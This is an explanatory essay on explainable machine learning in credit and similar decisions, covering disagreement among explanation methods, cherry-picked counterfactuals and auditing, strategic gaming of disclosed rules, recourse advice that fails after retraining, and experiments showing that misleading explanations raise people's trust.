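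A model's decision boundary separates the cases it accepts from those it refuses. Models with similar accuracy can have quite different boundaries, and therefore different explanations. On a standard set of German credit data, Bordt and colleagues compared two models that were right in 76 and 74 per cent of test cases. For a typical person who got the same decision from both models, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. A bank that chose between these models on accuracy alone might not notice that it was also choosing its explanations.

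A method such as SHAP compares the applicant with a set of people called the reference data. So far, the toy lender has compared the applicant with the average of all applicants. The table shows what happens if the lender compares the applicant with only one group and leaves the average income and years in the job unchanged.

| Reference group | Income | Years in job | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
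| All applicants (average G = 0.5) | −10 | −8 | −6 | −24 |
| The applicant's own group (G = 0) | −10 | −8 | 0 | −18 |
| The favoured group (G = 1) | −10 | −8 | −12 | −30 |

Group membership ranks last in the first row, contributes nothing in the second and ranks first in the third, although the model and the applicant are the same in all three. Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The second row explains why this applicant scored lower than others in the same group, and group membership can't be part of that answer because all of them share it. A lender could defend choosing the second row by saying that it compares the applicant with similar people. Even the sign of a contribution can change. If the lender compared the applicant with other refused applicants, whose average income might be 35, income would contribute +5.

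### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. Most judged disagreement by whether the explanations differed in their top features, the order of those features or the direction of their effects. One described two explanations that differed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

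Their experiments suggest that how much the methods disagree depends heavily on the data. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, two methods typically agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.9. A provider therefore has much more room to choose among explanations in some applications than in others.

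In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so even an honest analyst who does it will tend to discard surprising ones, such as the LIME explanation showing that a classifier of religious posts relied on message headers.

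Fourteen participants had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The paper's main finding, that 86 per cent of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, thus comes from 12 people. It gives reason to doubt that the profession has an agreed procedure, but the sample is too small for a good estimate of how many data scientists lack one.

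Different programs can also produce different counterfactuals for the same decision. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) give the results of several programs for one rejected applicant in an Australian data set with 14 inputs. One program changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, a third changed all 14 inputs, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) compared more than 192,000 explanations from 12 methods across 40 data sets, and found that someone choosing among several counterfactuals could include or exclude particular features at will.

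Variety also has advantages for the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a counterfactual is always correct, in the sense that the change would reverse the decision, but may be useless to a particular person. For example, an applicant who can't earn more may be able to wait. The applicant loses this advantage if the provider sees the whole list but shows them only one item.

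A regulator might respond by trusting an explanation only if several methods agree on it. However, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. Developers may have good reasons to want consistent explanations, but if they can train for agreement, agreement becomes weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, just as a fidelity score does once someone has optimised for it.

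### What counts as cherry-picking

Goethals and colleagues discuss why a provider might choose an explanation that works against the recipient's interests. It might want to hide discrimination, avoid blame for an error, or earn money, for instance by advising a job applicant to learn a programming language and showing an advertisement for a course beside the advice. It might also give unwanted applicants advice that is hard to follow. These are scenarios rather than documented cases. In each one the explanation is technically correct, so a rule against false statements would not prevent it.

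A rule against selective statements needs a definition. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by James Hinns and colleagues, proposes one based on the set of models the provider considered, the set of explanation methods, and a utility function that scores how good an explanation is for a given applicant. Running every method on every model produces a set of candidate explanations for that applicant. The provider ranks them by utility, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the criterion the provider really uses.

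In one example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. Any one of five counterfactual changes would have got her the loan.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | 30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | 26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
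| e4 | 35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | 30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A lender that prefers explanations that change the fewest inputs should send e1, which tells the applicant that her gender mattered. Sending e3 instead to avoid mentioning gender would be cherry-picking.

The last column ranks the same candidates by distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Income and age are rescaled so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five candidates is 0 and the highest is 1, and a change of gender or job counts as 1. For e3 the changes are 0.1 in income, 0.2 in age and 1 for the job, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 1) = 1.025. This is the smallest distance of the five; for e1 it is √(0.09 + 1) = 1.044. A lender that has already chosen e3 can therefore tell an auditor that it ranks by distance, which is a respectable criterion.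 Hinns and colleagues call this kind of incomplete disclosure omittance.

e3 wins only narrowly, and its win depends on e4. The income scale runs up to 35,000 only because e4 is among the candidates. If e4 had an income of 45,000 instead, the distances would be 1.011 for e1 and 1.021 for e3, and e1 would win on both criteria. So e4, which would never be sent to the applicant, can determine whether the explanation she receives mentions her gender.

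A lender that had always ranked by distance would also have sent e3, and under the definition it would have done nothing wrong. The two lenders differ only in the criterion they really used, which no outsider can observe. If a lender's real criterion had always been never to mention gender, e3 would be at the top of its ranking, so under a literal reading of the definition that lender would have done nothing wrong either. Hinns and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the criterion is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the outcome. They don't say what makes a criterion sound, and they explicitly do not consider whether it is fair. Much of the dispute in a real case would be about that question.

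Choosing the counterfactual with the fewest changes can also produce ties. The toy lender's three counterfactuals each change one input, so the tie-breaking rule decides which one the applicant receives. A rule that lists income first would never show this applicant the counterfactual that changes the group, and no one could call the result cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues say that frequent ties cast doubt on whether a criterion is sound.

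### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then simulated a provider that withholds counterfactuals mentioning sex, relationship or marital status, and asked whether an auditor would notice. They used a version of DiCE that searches at random and the same kind of census data as Bordt and colleagues. They considered three levels of access.

An auditor with full procedural access has the code, the data, the model, the stated criterion and the random seeds, which make a random search repeatable. The simulated provider ran DiCE ten times for each person, giving it ten candidates to choose from. When it claimed to rank them by distance, the auditor could repeat the runs and find closer candidates than the ones reported. When it claimed to prefer the fewest changes, there were no discrepancies among the first ten people, because the withheld candidates required no fewer changes than the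 reported ones. There were eight discrepancies among the first 100 people.

That result is partly due to sample size. If eight per cent of cases contain a discrepancy, an auditor who picks ten at random will miss all of them about 43 per cent of the time, and needs 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A larger audit is an easy remedy for this part of the problem, but it cannot reveal models or methods that the provider tried and never disclosed, because the auditor can only repeat what the provider has declared.

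An auditor with partial access lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds of the model and of the counterfactual search, and ran each version twice, once with all inputs open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted explanations were better, meaning that they changed fewer inputs on average, even though the search program, DiCE, had fewer options. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and excluding some inputs can steer it away from pointless changes.

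The restricted runs did not score better in the other 75 pairs, so an auditor who could compare many runs of both kinds might still see a difference. But an auditor normally receives one set of explanations, and its average quality is poor evidence of whether the provider held anything back. The experiment covers one data set and one family of programs, and does not measure how often real providers hold explanations back.

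At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the explanations, as when refused applicants or journalists pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable at this level if there are no restrictions on the models, the methods or the criterion. If every possible model and method is admissible, any conceivable explanation is the output of some combination of the two, and so is a candidate. To clear the provider, an auditor would have to show that no other candidate ranks above the explanation in the letter, and in general no finite procedure can do that.

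The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. "Every possible method" includes a program that sends the same sentence to everyone, and no real lender chooses from so wide a range. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the number of distinct explanations is enormous but usually finite. An auditor who knows the criterion needs to find only one better candidate to show cherry-picking, but has to check all of them to rule it out.

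A second proposition shows that restricting the model makes detection easier. Suppose a lender claims to use a weighted sum, but tells one refused applicant to earn more than 50,000 and another to earn less. In a weighted sum, more income either always helps or always hurts, so at least one explanation cannot come from the model the lender described.

Pooled letters could catch the toy lender in a similar way. Our applicant has an income of 40 and two years in the job, and needs 12,000 more. A member of the favoured group with an income of 32 and the same two years scores 32 + 8 + 12 = 52, and needs 8,000 more. Together, the letters show that the first person needs an income of 52 and the second needs only 40. This would disprove a claim by the lender that it considers only income and time in the job, even though neither letter mentions the group. If the model had hundreds of inputs, the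 gap could have many other explanations, so this approach works much better for simple models.

### Random variation and deliberate selection

An explanation can change between two runs without anyone choosing to change it. Martens and colleagues list "unstable" and "cherry-picked" as separate ways for explanations to go wrong. Their example of an unstable explanation is a SHAP program that produces two different sets of important features from two random seeds. Their example of a cherry-picked one is a lender that recommends more income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan, but intentionally withholds the fact that being male would have been enough.

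Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations can vary without deliberate manipulation. They kept the model and the person fixed and reran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 people as the reference data. With a neural network on a consumer credit data set of 45,000 records, two runs for the same person disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On two smaller data sets, the leading feature stayed first about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

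The toy lender shows how a small difference between samples can reorder the reasons. If the sampled applicants have an average income of 49 and an average of 4.3 years in the job, income contributes −9 and time in the job −9.2. The main reason for the refusal is now a short time in the job. Hwang and colleagues found that a common measure of stability, based on how much the numbers move overall, hardly detected such reordering. A provider could therefore truthfully report stable explanations while applicants received different main reasons.

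A dishonest provider can use this variation as an excuse, but its selection should still be detectable across many cases. Suppose the toy lender chose at random among its three tied explanations. A third of applicants in our applicant's position would then learn about the group, and the chance that 20 letters in a row would omit it is (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. An auditor who saw those 20 letters could reject the claim that the lender chose at random.

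The auditor still could not infer a bad motive, because applicants cannot change their group to get a loan, and a provider that wants to give useful advice has good reason to leave sensitive features out of its explanations. Goethals and colleagues note that DiCE lets its user choose which features may appear, and that its counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination if the user excludes the sensitive ones. A considerate provider and a deceptive one would choose the same setting. The difficulty arises because the same letter is expected both to show applicants how to get a loan and to help them contest the refusal. Deciding in advance what each letter must contain is therefore more promising than looking for intent.

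### Limiting the provider's choice

Hinns and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend rules for how providers generate explanations, rather than attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A provider would declare its method, settings, criterion, seeds and amount of computation beforehand. This prevents it from looking at five candidates and then picking the criterion that favours e3. But the provider could still try several procedures on last year's applicants and declare the one with the most convenient results.

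Standardisation would also address that if a regulator or an industry body, rather than the provider, chose the procedure. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method suits which situation, with a say for the people affected and independent audits. Because agreement will take time, they propose requiring providers to disclose their method and settings in the meantime. They admit that there will probably never be one best method, so any standard would be partly arbitrary. That seems acceptable, since an arbitrary rule that binds every lender leaves less room for abuse than letting each lender choose among good methods.

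A standard can still lead to worse-supported explanations, even if it requires something as seemingly obvious as stability. Hwang and colleagues tested a way to make explanations more stable by replacing the random sample of people with a fixed summary of the data. The explanations varied much less from run to run, but on the large credit data set, between 78 and 90 per cent of them differed substantially in their top three features from the explanation based on all the data. With decision trees the figure was 89 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary random samples. These explanations are not exactly errors, because the summary defines a different comparison. But a lender that used this method to meet a stability rule would give applicants reasons further from those that the full data support.

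Reproducibility is the easiest of these safeguards to check, because an auditor only has to rerun the declared procedure and see whether it produces the same explanation. A match shows that the procedure could have produced the explanation, but the explanation may still be atypical, and the provider may have discarded other runs. Hinns and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the random seeds by policy or averaging results over several seeds.

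Hwang and colleagues also suggest reporting how explanations vary over repeated runs, so that a reader can see whether the main reason stays the same. The extra computation looks manageable for individual cases. Generating explanations for 9,000 people took them about 24 hours on one processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute. For counterfactuals, the equivalent is to send several, and the toy lender's applicant would have learned about the group from a letter listing all three. Real models have too many counterfactuals to list them all. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in the German credit data, so somebody has to choose which few to print, and without a rule the provider again makes that choice.

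## When applicants change their behaviour to fit the explanation

Once refused applicants learn which inputs count, they too can distort the measure by changing those inputs. This is the classic form of Goodhart's law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts a child's success at school, but parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

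A change is an improvement if it alters both the input and the outcome the input predicts, and gaming if it alters only the input. An applicant to the toy lender who moves to a better-paid job can afford larger repayments. One who works overtime for a month before applying raises the income input by the same amount but is no more able to repay a year later. Recourse advice, the provider's suggestion of what to change, can lead to either.

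### When changing an input is worth the cost

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game with two moves. The decision-maker first publishes a rule f. Each person, with inputs x, can then switch to other inputs y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. The rule gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, so moving from refusal to acceptance is worth 2. A refused person therefore changes their inputs if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2, and someone whom the rule already accepts does nothing. The decision-maker wants its decisions to be right for people as they were before they changed anything, so the model treats every change as gaming.

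When applicants change their behaviour to fit an explanation, they can make the lender's prediction less reliable. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 5,000 in the bank on the day they apply, and all balances are in whole thousands. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 have enough savings, and 380 of those repay. The lender tells the other 600 by letter that they would have got the loan with savings of 5,000.

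Approval is worth 350 to each rejected applicant, and borrowing from a friend for a few days costs 100 per 1,000. Applicants who are up to 3,000 short of the threshold can reach it for 300 or less, so they borrow, reapply and return the friend's money the next day. Those who are 4,000 short would have to pay 400, so they give up. Suppose that 300 applicants borrow from friends, and that 195 of them repay the lender.

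| | Approved | Repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with their own savings | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| People who borrowed the savings | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| Everyone approved after the letters | 700 | 575 | 82% |

If the lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 1,000 on each default, a profit of 18,000 becomes a loss of 67,500. The lender needs a repayment rate of about 91 per cent to break even.

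The lender could raise the bar to 8,000. People with 5,000 of their own can still borrow the other 3,000, but people with 4,000 would need to borrow too much. The lender therefore approves the original 400, and the repayment rate returns to 95 per cent. But honest savers with 5,000, 6,000 or 7,000 now have to pay to look richer than they are. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the decision-maker raises a bar from 50 to 52 and qualified people at 50 and 51 must pay to reach it.

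A better remedy would be to use the average balance over a year. Holding a friend's 3,000 for twelve months costs much more than holding it for a few days, and hardly anyone would do it for a gain of 350. Hardt and colleagues give a method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as the price of additional books. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

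### The case against secrecy

Many providers argue for disclosing little because people could game the system. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples. Credit card companies say that people would game their risk scores if they knew how the scores worked. The US tax authority keeps secret both its formula for selecting returns to audit and the resulting scores.

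Cofone and Strandburg argue that such fears are overstated, because disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under four conditions:

1. The decision relies on proxies with a loose connection to what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns inputs that people are able to change.
3. Changing those inputs is worth the cost, both one by one and in whatever combination the model requires.
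4. The change improves the score without improving the person's real eligibility.

Each condition excludes many cases. An employer who prefers tall people for stacking shelves can safely disclose this, because short applicants can't make themselves taller, though they can object that the lower shelves need filling too. A borrower who learns that lenders reward prompt payment and starts paying on time has received a "tutorial in good financial behaviour". Providers can nearly always disclose what a model predicts. For instance, telling prisoners that a parole model predicts rearrest doesn't show them how to lower the prediction, but it lets them object that being arrested is not the same as committing a crime.

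They also count some successful gaming as a benefit, when it corrects a model's mistakes. In the savings example, 195 of the 300 people who borrowed were good customers whom the lender had wrongly refused. The lender still loses money, because the other 105 defaulted and cost it far more than it earns from the 195 good loans. But a regulator who cares about the applicants might judge the outcome less harshly than the lender.

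Cofone and Strandburg expect some providers to exaggerate the danger of gaming, because secrecy can hide bias or careless design as well as protect a good model. They also point out that the danger is most real for providers with weak proxies, which gives those providers a convenient excuse for hiding them. These providers could look for better proxies instead. A software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines has good reason to keep that secret. If it used grades in programming courses, it could say so openly and might get better programmers.

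This seems right about general disclosures, such as a list of inputs without their weights, but it is less reassuring about the explanations that refused applicants receive. Cofone and Strandburg rely heavily on complexity. They argue that a model with hundreds of inputs is hard to game because a person would have to work out which ones to change together. A counterfactual explanation removes that difficulty, because the provider's program has already found a small change that works and the applicant only has to carry it out.

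They also cite income, employment and liquid assets as mortgage criteria that applicants cannot game, and say that Canadian banks disclose them without ill effect. The savings lender had trouble with liquid assets because it checked them on a single day. Whether people can game an input depends on how the lender measures it, so a provider that cites gaming as an objection should have to say which input people could game and why it can't measure that input better.

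A model may not stay secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about it can leak, and that outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who don't know the rule and estimate it from the data they have, such as what they can observe about others. Refusal letters add to that data, especially if applicants pool them.

### What people did when they learned the rule

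The most direct field evidence comes from Kenya, where lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they offered cash instead. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

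Some participants learned only the goal and the reward. Others also saw the formula and a calculator showing what each change in behaviour would earn. The standard formula for income added money for outgoing calls and subtracted it for outgoing texts. People who did not see the formula made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts than in ordinary weeks, both of which lower the reward. People who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the pattern fits Cofone and Strandburg's view that people need fairly detailed information to game a model.

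The effect on the predictions is clearer. Across three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), the typical error of the standard formulas was 23 per cent higher when participants could see the formulas ($4.93) than when the formulas were secret ($4.00).

Björkegren and colleagues then tested formulas designed for disclosure. In earlier weeks they had paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily each would change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. The new income formula therefore reduced the deduction for each outgoing text from 0.395 to 0.107 US cents. When disclosed, the new formulas had a typical error of $4.31, 8 per cent more than the standard formulas had when they were secret. In this experiment, a provider that prepared for disclosure could have avoided most of the resulting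 loss of accuracy.

The conditions were unusually favourable to gaming, because the formulas had only three inputs, people could practise with a calculator, and phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. But an average payment of about $3 a week is a weak incentive compared with a loan, and people with more at stake might try harder. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. A disclosed rule can therefore favour applicants who are good at gaming over equally deserving ones who are not.

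Evidence from real programmes mostly concerns public benefits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, to appear poorer. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned how a benefit formula worked, manipulation of it reached the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Cofone and Strandburg consider false data a limited problem because decision-makers can use verified records, but those records help less in countries where agencies cannot easily observe income.

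In a survey from Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving in digital accounts. People who saved for this reason were responding to what they believed about the lender's rule. Some may have moved money around for show, and others may have become more reliable borrowers by saving, but the survey figure does not separate the two groups.

### When following the advice does not help

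Providers' own advice can encourage gaming. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict whether a visitor without a recent test has Covid. The model's predictions are based on symptoms, so a program that generates counterfactual explanations may recommend cough drops, which would get the visitor admitted without curing the infection.

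The same paper simulates an employer whose model predicts programming skill partly from causes of skill, such as a degree, and partly from signs of it, such as how often an applicant saves changes to code on the website GitHub. The standard counterfactual method recommended only more GitHub activity, which is easy to produce. The model accepted the applicants who followed this advice, but almost none of them had become qualified.

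König and colleagues propose to change what the program searches for. Improvement-focused recourse is not the cheapest change that reverses the decision but the cheapest action *a* for which

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the person really is qualified afterwards, do(a) means that they carry out the action, x is their present data and γ is the confidence required. Acceptance then follows from improvement, provided that the model remains accurate for people who have acted. If improvement is 95 per cent likely and the model accepts anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified exceeds 50 per cent, the chance of acceptance is at least (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 90 per cent.

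In the simulation, this method recommended a degree or work experience, which is much harder for the applicant to get than GitHub activity. The method also requires knowing which inputs cause the outcome, and König and colleagues admit that this is rarely known. A lender has plenty of data on who repaid, but that data alone doesn't show whether savings make people reliable or reliable people save.

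Advice can also become outdated, because providers retrain their models. The savings lender's 300 borrowers all reapply with exactly 5,000. Suppose 100 of the honest savers also have exactly that much, and 95 of them repay. Of the 400 people with 5,000, 290 repay, or 72.5 per cent. A model retrained on these results would refuse anyone with 5,000, including the honest savers and the next person who follows the advice in last year's letter.

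König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, prove that people's responses to advice can invalidate it in this way only under certain conditions. If no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, either the advice must tell people to change a mere effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or the advice must depend on such an effect.

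The second source means that even advice to get a degree can fail. In their example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55 per cent of these are qualified, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. Everyone is active on GitHub except unqualified applicants without a degree. The company accepts anyone who is active and advises everyone else to get a degree.

The degree makes 18 per cent of them qualified, but their records look exactly like those of the earlier graduates, of whom 55 per cent were qualified. If a fifth of the data comes from people who followed the advice, the share of qualified people among all graduates falls to about 43 per cent. That is below the company's threshold of 50 per cent, so the retrained model refuses every graduate.

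König and colleagues constructed this case to show that the failure is possible, and they also prove that advice to change only causes is safe under several common assumptions. In simulations based on a real data set of college grades, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactual advice by nearly 80 per cent, but did not affect people who had followed improvement-focused advice. König and colleagues designed the simulations to make gaming the easier option, so the 80 per cent is not an estimate of how often advice fails in practice.

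Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, continue the retraining over many rounds. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, and they describe the resulting advice as "moving goalposts". They look for a stable model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged after people have responded to it. On credit card data from Taiwan, repeated retraining reached such a model within a few rounds. On a partly synthetic loan data set, it never did so when people responded strongly, although smaller, gradual updates did better. The more strongly people responded, the worse a model trained without regard to their responses performed compared with one that allowed for them.

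All three studies of recourse calculate how people would respond from causal relationships the researchers specified or estimated. None follows refused applicants to see whether they acted on a letter, got the loan and repaid it. Lenders that send such letters and keep repayment records could find out.

A provider could protect applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. The 2022 paper on improvement-focused recourse points out that, if the advice leads only to gaming, the promise is a "binding commitment to misclassification". The savings lender would lose 85,500 on the 300 borrowers if it honoured its letters. Without such a promise, applicants risk spending money or years on a change that no longer counts. A lender that had to honour its letters would have a strong reason to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers.

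Even good advice is of little use to an applicant whom the lender should have accepted. Of the 600 people without enough savings, at least the 195 who borrowed and repaid had no need to improve. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the refusal was correct. These applicants had reason to contest it.

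## Whether people trust explanations that hide what a model does

A wrongly refused applicant will contest the decision only if they suspect a mistake, and a reassuring explanation can remove that suspicion. A provider would gain little by leaving something important out of an explanation if readers could sense the omission. Researchers have tested whether readers can, often by showing people a model they ought to distrust and varying the explanation.

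In these experiments, "trust" means three different things. Reported trust is how much people say they trust a model, usually in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people's own answers match the model's. Warranted trust means accepting the model's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 100% |
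| B | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% |
| C | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% |

B and C agree with the model equally often, but B catches every error and C catches none. All three might still give the model six out of seven in a questionnaire. To measure warranted trust, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong and include enough of them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which deals with text written by language models, gives each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Most experiments on models that make decisions about people measure only reported trust or agreement.

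### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani, whose theorems gave conditions under which a misleading explanation passes its checks, also ran the first direct test of whether such an explanation persuades people. They recruited 47 law students who were all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, including 16 who said they knew them in depth. The students reviewed 37 facts that American courts had recorded about defendants and marked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court.

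Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender, ignored the two facts that the students most wanted it to use, and predicted correctly for 83 per cent of the defendants held back for testing. The model was a list of readable rules, so students could read it directly. Of the original 47 students, 41 took part in this stage, and each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked them whether they would trust the underlying model "enough to deploy it".

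| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than students who saw the model itself. All three explanations had almost the same high fidelity, so differences in fidelity can hardly explain the result. The students' reasons support this, since they mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not stop students from trusting the model.

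The figure of 9.8 is very uncertain. With 41 students in four groups, 9.1 per cent must be one student out of 11, and a second "yes" in that group would have roughly halved the ratio. The evidence that a large difference exists is stronger, because if both versions were equally persuasive, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The difference between 70 and 88 per cent amounts to one or two students, so it is weak evidence that mentioning jail and missed court dates made the explanation more persuasive.

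This experiment measured reported trust with a single yes-or-no question. It could not measure agreement, because the students had no individual bail decisions to accept or reject. Nearly everyone who saw the real rules rejected them, which suggests that the trust was unwarranted. The students who trusted the model had looked for the inputs that a compliance officer would look for, and the explanation did not mention those inputs, so their trust was not due to carelessness.

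The six remaining students used a program that let them explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense, because a reader who can ask about race doesn't depend on the provider to mention it, as long as the program answers truthfully.

### More information about a discriminatory model

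The bail explanations misled students by naming some inputs and omitting others. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but largely irrelevant information can also mislead. Using data on about 20,000 candidates for the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise, they built a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

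The model was right for 93.7 per cent of candidates, but 94.8 per cent of candidates passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right more often. The two methods differ only for Black men, all of whom the discriminatory model predicts will fail. Because it gets 11 fewer predictions right per 1,000 candidates, the Black men who passed must have outnumbered those who failed by about 11 per 1,000 candidates. Discrimination made the model less accurate as well as unfair, but a reader who sees only the 93.7 per cent figure cannot know this.

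The experiment had 83 participants, recruited online and divided at random into three groups:

- The 28 people in the baseline group saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
- The 27 people in the second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The 28 people in the third group saw all of this, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results.

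Each participant reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups, a difference of about one candidate in eight. They also followed the model in a larger share of its errors, 89.3 per cent against 75.3 per cent, which is the closest the experiment comes to measuring warranted trust. The average score on the trust questionnaire was 25.3 with the most information and 16.8 at baseline. The middle group scored 20.1, not significantly different from either. Satisfaction with the explanation was also higher with the most information, at 34.2 compared with 26.4 in the other two groups.

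The results for perceived fairness were weaker. Participants rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7 at baseline and 4.8 in each of the other groups, a significant difference. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups, although the averages differed in the expected direction. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, calculated that it needed about 179 people in four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Correll and colleagues had fewer than half as many in three groups. So their experiment is better evidence that extra information raises trust and agreement than that it makes a discriminatory model look fair.

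Participants' written comments show that the check was poor to begin with. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people noticed possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. But only three of 83 participants, one in each group, came close to working out what the model relied on, and nobody worked it out completely.

Some of the extra information may have been relevant. Someone judging whether a candidate will pass has good reason to look at how similar candidates did, and may then agree with the model without relying on it. This could explain some of the additional agreement, though it is a less natural explanation of the higher trust scores. The experiment also did not include a fair model for comparison, so the same charts might increase trust in any model. That would still be a problem for regulators, because providers have a reason to add charts if doing so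 increases trust.

### Reasons with no content

An explanation may persuade people even if it contains no information. The best-known evidence is a field experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which Langer and colleagues called "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. They counted the favour as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

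| Share who let the other person go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (of 15 people) | 93% (of 15) | 94% (of 16) |
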